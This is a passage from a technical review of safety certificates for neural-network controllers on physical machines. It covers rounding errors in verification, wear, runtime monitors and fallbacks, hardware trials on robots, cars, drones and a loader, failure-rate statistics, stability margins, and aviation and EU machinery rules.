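A safety proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An LMI solver stops when its matrix is positive semidefinite to within a small tolerance, so the exact inequality may fail by up to that amount. For the loop 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the smallest invariant interval has radius 0.2. If a solver returns 0.1999, the next state can reach 0.19995, so the interval is not invariant. The designer can require a small positive margin in the inequality and check the rounded result in exact arithmetic, which a radius of 0.201 passes.

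A projection that stops early can also return an input just outside the safe set, such as −0.299 when the largest safe input is −0.3. If the safe set is convex and Kx lies strictly inside it, the controller can correct this by moving the input slightly toward Kx. In this example Kx is −0.7, and moving the input 0.25% of the way there is enough.

Rounding in the network affects methods that verify the network instead of filtering its output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the difference between the verified network and the running program the implementation gap. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this gap can invalidate a proof. They found pairs of similar images that the running network classified differently, although a verifier had ruled this out.

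More careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that correct bounds on the ideal network need not contain the deployed network's output. One reason is that a floating-point sum depends on the order of its additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0 or 1. The order can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. They also built manipulated networks that behave normally in some computing environments and differently in others, and every verifier they tested missed at least some of them. They expect a practical remedy to require a fixed computing environment and bounds computed with the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network.

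*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much rounding matters for image classifiers, using a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For normally trained networks, a search found no false certificates at the usual perturbation sizes, only at sizes of about two millionths or less. When Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, the search found between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates to be false, although the networks were almost as accurate as before. Murray's fix adds a proven bound on the effect of rounding, and it loses few certificates on most of the tested networks.

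These attacks concern classifiers, where a tiny change can switch the answer. In a controller with a continuous output, rounding acts like a small extra disturbance. If it changes the input by at most 0.001, a design for |w| ≤ 0.101 covers it. Teuber and colleagues first prove how large an error the loop tolerates, then generate code that stays within it. For a simple robot controller, numbers of at most 17 bits were enough instead of 32, and the computation took 30 processor cycles instead of 68. A filter placed after the network makes the network's rounding irrelevant to safety because it checks the network's actual output, so only the filter's own arithmetic needs a proof. Abate, Bessa and colleagues, in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, include finite precision in the design of controllers for linear plants.

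One could also verify the program code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%. Verification tools may also contain bugs. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports that the library auto_LiRPA classified some networks as robust despite known counterexamples, and attributes this to the implementation because the underlying method is sound.

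### Wear and new operating conditions

A certificate computed for a new machine may not hold for the same machine after two years of wear. If the coefficient of x rises from 1.2 to 1.25, the filtered network at x = 1 can break its limit at the next step, while the linear law still has a wide margin. The simplest repair is to include the expected wear in the model. A filter designed for coefficients up to 1.3 requires an input of −0.4 or less at x = 1. Wear can also shift the equilibrium, a case that Talukder and Kumar leave to future work. In the running example, a leaking valve could cause such a shift by adding 0.05 at every step. The leak and the original disturbance can then add up to 0.15, which is outside W.

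An engineer can also update the model during the machine's life, but if the update raises the disturbance bound, the safe set shrinks. If the current state lies outside the new set, the machine loses its certificate at once. The update is safer when the machine is close to its target.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A monitor checks the assumptions while the machine runs. In the running example, it can compute the residual x⁺ − 1.2x − u, which equals w if the model is right, and raise an alarm when this exceeds 0.1. The alarm comes one step after the disturbance acts. If a filtered network applies −0.3 at x = 1 and w is 0.3, the state is already at 1.2 when the monitor detects the violation of W. The warning is useful only if the filter's disturbance bound is larger than the alarm threshold. If the filter is designed for 0.3 and the alarm threshold is 0.1, the same disturbance triggers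 the alarm while the state is still within its limit.

Measurement noise makes a monitor less sensitive. If each reading can be wrong by 0.05, the residual can reach 0.21 even when w is within its bound. The threshold has to be at least 0.21 to avoid false alarms, so a disturbance of up to 0.32 may go unnoticed.

Some failures barely change the residual. A constant error of 0.05 in the reading changes it by only 0.01. When a robot computes its position by adding up its own movements, a constant error cancels completely, so the four-legged robot could not have detected its sideways bias from its odometry. Detecting it requires an independent sensor, such as a camera that measures the distance to the obstacle. Wear can also go undetected while the machine operates near its target, because a coefficient error of 0.05 at x = 0.1 changes the residual by only 0.005.

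After an alarm, the machine can switch from the network to a simpler controller with its own certificate, which is called a Simplex architecture. In the running example, the linear law can take over at x = 1.2 and bring the next state to 0.9 even if the disturbance stays at 0.3. With the weaker actuator, however, a single disturbance of 0.15 at x = 0.5 moves the state to 0.55, and from there no fallback controller can guarantee that the state stays within the limit under further disturbances of 0.1.

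A fallback controller usually uses the same sensors and actuators as the network, so switching to it does not fix a failed actuator or a wrong position estimate. To handle these faults, the fallback needs its own sensor or actuator, or a way to stop the machine without either, such as a brake that closes when the power is cut.

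## What have physical trials shown, and what do regulators ask for?

Most of the results so far come from simulation, where the programmer sets the largest possible disturbance instead of having to determine it for a physical machine. Earlier sections described two physical trials, on an air-hockey arm and a four-legged robot. Others have tested safety filters and neural networks that imitate planners on machines weighing from less than a gram to 23 tons.

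### A robot arm that imitates a robust planner

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues applied the method of Hertneck and colleagues to an industrial arm in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019). The system's eight states are the angles and speeds of four joints, and its four inputs are joint accelerations. Motor controllers turn each requested acceleration into torques, and their error is the main disturbance. Nubert and colleagues measured the disturbance by recording motions of the arm and comparing each step with the model's prediction. The largest difference was 0.06, and they designed the controller to tolerate 0.1. The differences grew with the requested acceleration, so the bound may not hold for accelerations larger than those recorded.

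The first tests used the robust planner itself, which solved its optimization problem every 0.4 seconds. In thousands of runs, each with its own starting state and target, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle.

They then ran a network that imitated a version of the planner that used a time step of 0.04 seconds. The network has about five million weights and learned from about 50 million planner solutions. It made each decision in 1 millisecond, 200 times faster than the planner, and the arm responded within 40 milliseconds instead of 400 to 800.

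The planner's clean record does not extend to the network. To simplify training, the network imitated a planner that only had to keep the arm from hitting itself. The proof divides the design disturbance between the model's error and the network's error, and in simulation the network's error stayed within its share at only about 90% of sampled points. If the misses were independent, only 7% of one-second motions would meet the condition throughout. On the real arm, the commands sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, mainly because a large feedback gain amplified measurement noise. Nubert and colleagues saw no failures in these experiments, but they leave a statistical guarantee for the robot to future work. Hose and colleagues point out that a network that passes a statistical test may still produce a faulty input, so they check every plan online.

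### Networks that decide a thousand times a second

In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) flew a 750-milligram robot. Its network imitates a robust planner and runs on an external computer, which receives the robot's position from cameras. The researchers repeated most maneuvers five times. In a series of sharp turns, the typical position error was 2.9 centimeters in still air, 4.6 in a wind of 1.6 meters per second, and 4.7 when the thrust commands were wrong by 33%. The robot also did ten flips in 11 seconds, although its power cable wrapped around it twice.

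In a separate test, every flight succeeded when the network made at least 200 decisions a second. At 50 a second, the position error rose almost sixfold and the success rate fell by 60%.

Hsiao and colleagues built the planner's tube by simulating the robot under many random disturbances and drawing a box around the resulting deviations. A rarer disturbance sequence could push the robot outside that box, so the tube has a weaker basis than the flights might suggest. The earlier *Robust, High-Rate Trajectory Tracking on Insect-Scale Soft-Actuated Aerial Robots* (2022) used a linear model, for which the tube is a robust invariant set, but a model linearized around hovering cannot describe a flip. *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021) had already used a tube to train a network for a multirotor from a single demonstration. If the flapping robot's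 state leaves the tube, a simpler controller takes over and lands the robot.

A trial can also be too easy to show whether a controller is safe. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, trained a network to keep the hammer inside a power wrench from striking the end of its groove. In simulation, the network stayed within 2% of the planner in 97.99% of 35,000 trajectories, which gives a lower bound of 97.1% at 99% confidence. A conventional speed controller broke the limit repeatedly. But the hardware test of the network lasted about a second, or some 40 impacts, and neither controller broke the limit under that moderate load.

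The 97.1% also measures only imitation. The wrench's planner has no disturbance bound and softens its limits with slack, so copying it closely does not give the network a safety proof. On the real wrench, the angle between hammer and spindle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, which Benazet and colleagues take as a sign of model error.

### Safety filters on cars and a wheeled loader

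In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) put a predictive filter on a 1:28 scale model car and ran it on a track 80 centimeters wide. The filter planned 0.75 seconds ahead, 80 times a second. When a human driver deliberately swerved toward the wall, the filter kept the car on the track. A network then learned to race on the physical car by imitating a planner. The filter corrected the network often in the first round of training and hardly at all a few rounds later. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), a platform for miniature cars, includes a filter of the same type.

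The theorem behind this filter does not fully cover the car, because it assumes an exact model with no disturbance set, and the filter softens the track limits with slack. Tearle and colleagues computed the terminal set with LMIs for 21 values of the track's curvature, then searched for counterexamples from 1,000 random starting points and found none. The set is invariant only while the curvature stays constant, so the proof does not cover transitions between straights and bends. They observed that the controller handles these transitions in practice.

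Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested a full-size electric car near the limit of its tires' grip. Here the network is part of the filter and estimates the smallest distance between the car and the edge of its lane over the next 12 seconds, given the best possible steering and the worst disturbance in a chosen range. The filter compares 129 candidate inputs and applies the one closest to the driver's request that keeps this estimate high enough.

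A professional driver tried to leave the lane, and a safety filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. A conventional racing controller also drove 50 timed laps with the filter on. The car's center of gravity stayed in the lane in every session, with accelerations up to about 1 g. The intended guarantee doesn't cover the corners of the car.

Sahin and colleagues call their result an "uncertified certificate" because nobody has proved that the network's estimates are correct. They did test one assumption on the car, which is that the filter knows the tires' friction coefficient. The true value was about 0.92, and the car stayed in its lane when they gave the filter values from 0.80 to 1.00. In simulation, an error of 0.10 was also harmless, but an error of 0.20 in either direction led to violations in at least 40% of runs. The trials on the car did not test errors that large. The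 car also stayed in its lane even though measurements showed that its maximum acceleration differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions.

Such a network is hard to check even offline. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), which also tested a learned filter on a full-size vehicle, could not compute the exact safe set for comparison, so it used a larger network with more training as the reference.

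In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) worked with a 23.2-ton loader whose sensors do not report the current gear or the hydraulic pressure. One network controls the engine so that the loader responds to speed commands in a simple, predictable way. A second network issues commands to follow the planned path, and a filter corrects them four times a second. The filter predicts the loader's motion with a simple model and adds a safety margin to account for the model's errors.

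Without the filter, the loader strayed up to 0.87, 1.54 and 1.91 meters from three test paths. The 1.54-meter deviation occurred on a slope, where the loader overshot a turning point. The filter's model assumes flat ground, so its margin has to cover deviations like this. Roullier and colleagues report that the complete system ran in real time and kept the loader safe under production conditions. The margin is an engineering estimate, and the comparison they show of the model with the machine covers 30 seconds.

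### Drones with and without a filter

A filter can also run during training, as it did on the model car. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) did this for a small quadrotor and then flew each controller five times on a real one. The disturbance bound, 0.1267, came from the largest difference between a linear model and recorded flights. It was much larger than the bound in the simulated experiments, which probably made the filter more conservative. Even with softened limits, filtering reduced violations during training by a factor of more than 17 compared with one baseline and five compared with another.

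*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) removed the safety filter before flight. The drones had to avoid stacks of buckets with a radius of 16 centimeters, which the network treated as 30 centimeters. In 18 flights, a drone entered this enlarged zone four times, but no propeller came within 3 centimeters of a bucket. Whether these flights count as violation-free depends on which limit is checked. In one layout, two drones touched because the network steered them toward each other. A filter running in flight could have rejected those commands.

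A safety certificate can fail even when the system stays within its limits. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor with a filter but no learned controller flew through a hallway full of obstacles. It stayed within all its original limits, but model error pushed the barrier function, which should have stayed positive, slightly below zero, a violation that counting collisions would not have revealed.

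### The trials compared

| Trial | Plant | Disturbance bound | Updates per second | Runs and violations | Baseline on hardware | Assumptions checked on hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nubert and colleagues, planner | arm, 8 states, 4 inputs | 0.1, from measured errors up to 0.06 | 2.5 | thousands, no collisions | none | model error measured |
| Nubert and colleagues, network | same arm | shared by model and network error | 25 | no failures seen, input limits sometimes exceeded | the planner | network error checked only in simulation |
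| Tearle and colleagues | model car, 6 states, 2 inputs | none | 80 | several laps, car stayed on track | none | no |
| Hsiao and colleagues | flapping robot, 13 states, 3 inputs | set sampled in simulation | 1,000 | mostly 5 per maneuver, errors under 5 cm | earlier controllers | tube monitored in flight |
| Benazet and colleagues | wrench, 4 states, 1 input | none | 1,000 | about 1 second, limit kept | speed controller, limit also kept | no, but an offset revealed model error |
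| Sahin and colleagues | car, 8 states, 2 inputs | chosen range | state measured 200 times | 50 laps plus driver sessions, none outside lane | same filter with other training data | friction varied, model error found |
| Roullier and colleagues | loader, 10 states in the filter, 2 commands | margin for model error | 4 | production runs, reported safe | network without filter | model compared over 30 seconds |

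Only the robot-arm planner combines a robustness theorem, a measured disturbance and a large number of runs, and it is not a neural network. The networks with the strongest proofs have been tested only in simulation. For example, Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrated their coverage proof on simulated plants, and the power-grid results in earlier sections also came from simulations. The heating controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) was simulated too. It cut costs by 64.5% compared with a rule-based controller while a filter enforced its limits.

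### What a clean record says about the failure rate

Suppose a machine violates a limit in a fraction p of independent trials. It then gets through n trials without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that is compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. The exact bound is 45% for five flights, 5.8% for 50 laps, and 0.1% for 3,000 runs. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

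These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Fifty laps on the same dry track with the same tires provide much less evidence than fifty laps on different days and surfaces, and none about performance in rain.

A controller can pass many trials even when the disturbance bound assumed in its safety proof is wrong. In the running example, suppose the filter is designed for |w| ≤ 0.1, but the true disturbance exceeds this bound once in 10,000 steps. Suppose also that the state is close enough to its limit for this to matter in one step out of 100, independently of the disturbance. A violation then occurs about once in a million steps, so a hundred trials of 100 steps would all pass with a probability of about 99%. The proof covers disturbance sequences that no trial would ever produce, but it doesn't test whether W is large enough.

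A trial also tests effects that the model leaves out, such as delay, sensor bias and worn actuators, if they occur during the trial. Each step gives a new measurement of the disturbance, so an engineer who records these measurements as well as violations can apply the 3/n rule to the assumption |w| ≤ 0.1. Even 1,000 independent measurements within the bound are still consistent with the assumption failing in 0.3% of steps, or 27 times an hour at the planner's rate of 2.5 steps a second.

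### Training a network to meet stability margins

Aerospace engineers often state robustness as gain and phase margins, which don't require a disturbance set. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response can grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate. At one cycle per second, a phase margin of 20° corresponds to a delay of 0.056 seconds. In the running example, if the actuator multiplies each command by k, the loop under u = −0.7x has the coefficient 1.2 − 0.7k and is stable for k between 0.29 and 3.14.

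The two margins treat gain and lag separately, so a loop with large margins for both can still become unstable if gain and lag change together by a tiny amount. A disk margin covers simultaneous changes. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, train networks to meet one. They model the possible changes at the plant's input as an unknown component that amplifies signals by less than α and may be nonlinear and vary with time. This component enters the same kind of LMI as the network's activations, and training proceeds as in their work on dissipativity.

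The method was tested in simulation on the flexible rod on a cart, with α = 0.353. For the rigid-rod model used in the certificate, this guarantees stability for any constant gain factor between 0.70 and 1.43 (about 3 decibels either way), or for up to 20° of phase lag. It does not establish the same margin for the flexible rod. On a reward scale from 0 to 4,000, the certified network scored about 2,250, compared with 1,500 for a linear controller with the same margin and 3,000 for networks without any guarantee. Military specifications for flight control have traditionally required margins of 6 decibels and 45°, which would take an α of about 0.83. The experiment does not show how much reward the network would lose at that level.

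A stability margin also doesn't guarantee that the state stays within its limits. With k = 0.35, the scalar loop is still stable, but a disturbance of 0.1 takes the state from x = 1 to 1.055.

### What regulators ask for

Junnarkar and colleagues say that the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules include gain and phase margins, citing its standards for large passenger aircraft. The same standards require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the agency's guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on analysis, redundancy and a controlled development process.

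In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union's aviation agency, EASA, asks for what it calls learning assurance. Applicants should define the conditions under which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and give quantitative bounds on how well the network generalizes. They should also verify that converting the trained network into onboard software has not changed its properties. The guidance was not binding, and EASA left reinforcement learning to a later edition. A network that imitates a planner learns from labeled examples, so it fits this framework more easily than one trained by trial and error.

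The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, covers industrial machinery, including wheeled loaders. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. An autonomous machine with such evolving behavior must also stay within its defined task and movement space. A network with frozen weights may not count as having evolving behavior. If a conventional filter enforces the limits, a manufacturer could also argue that the filter, not the network, is the safety component.

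### Where a certificate fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A robust invariant set can support one step in that argument, from the assumption about W to the claim that the machine stays within X. For the EU's machinery rule, X could be the permitted movement space. A proved bound on the approximation error can help show that EASA's requirement on generalization is met, and a disk margin can help show the same for a requirement stated in decibels and degrees.

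The certificate takes X and W as given. A hazard analysis has to show that staying within X prevents harm, and measurements or physical arguments have to justify W. The manufacturer also needs evidence that the software computes what the proof assumes and that sensors and actuators work reliably enough.

The certificate also means that, if its other assumptions hold, the machine violates a limit no more often than a disturbance leaves W. A thousand independent hours of data without a disturbance outside W show only that the rate of such disturbances is below 0.003 per hour. If a separate backup system catches all but one in 1,000 of these events, and its failures are unrelated to the disturbance, the combined rate is below three in a million per hour. That upper bound is still 3,000 times the aviation target. Closing the gap requires either a physical reason why disturbances cannot leave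 W or a wider W.
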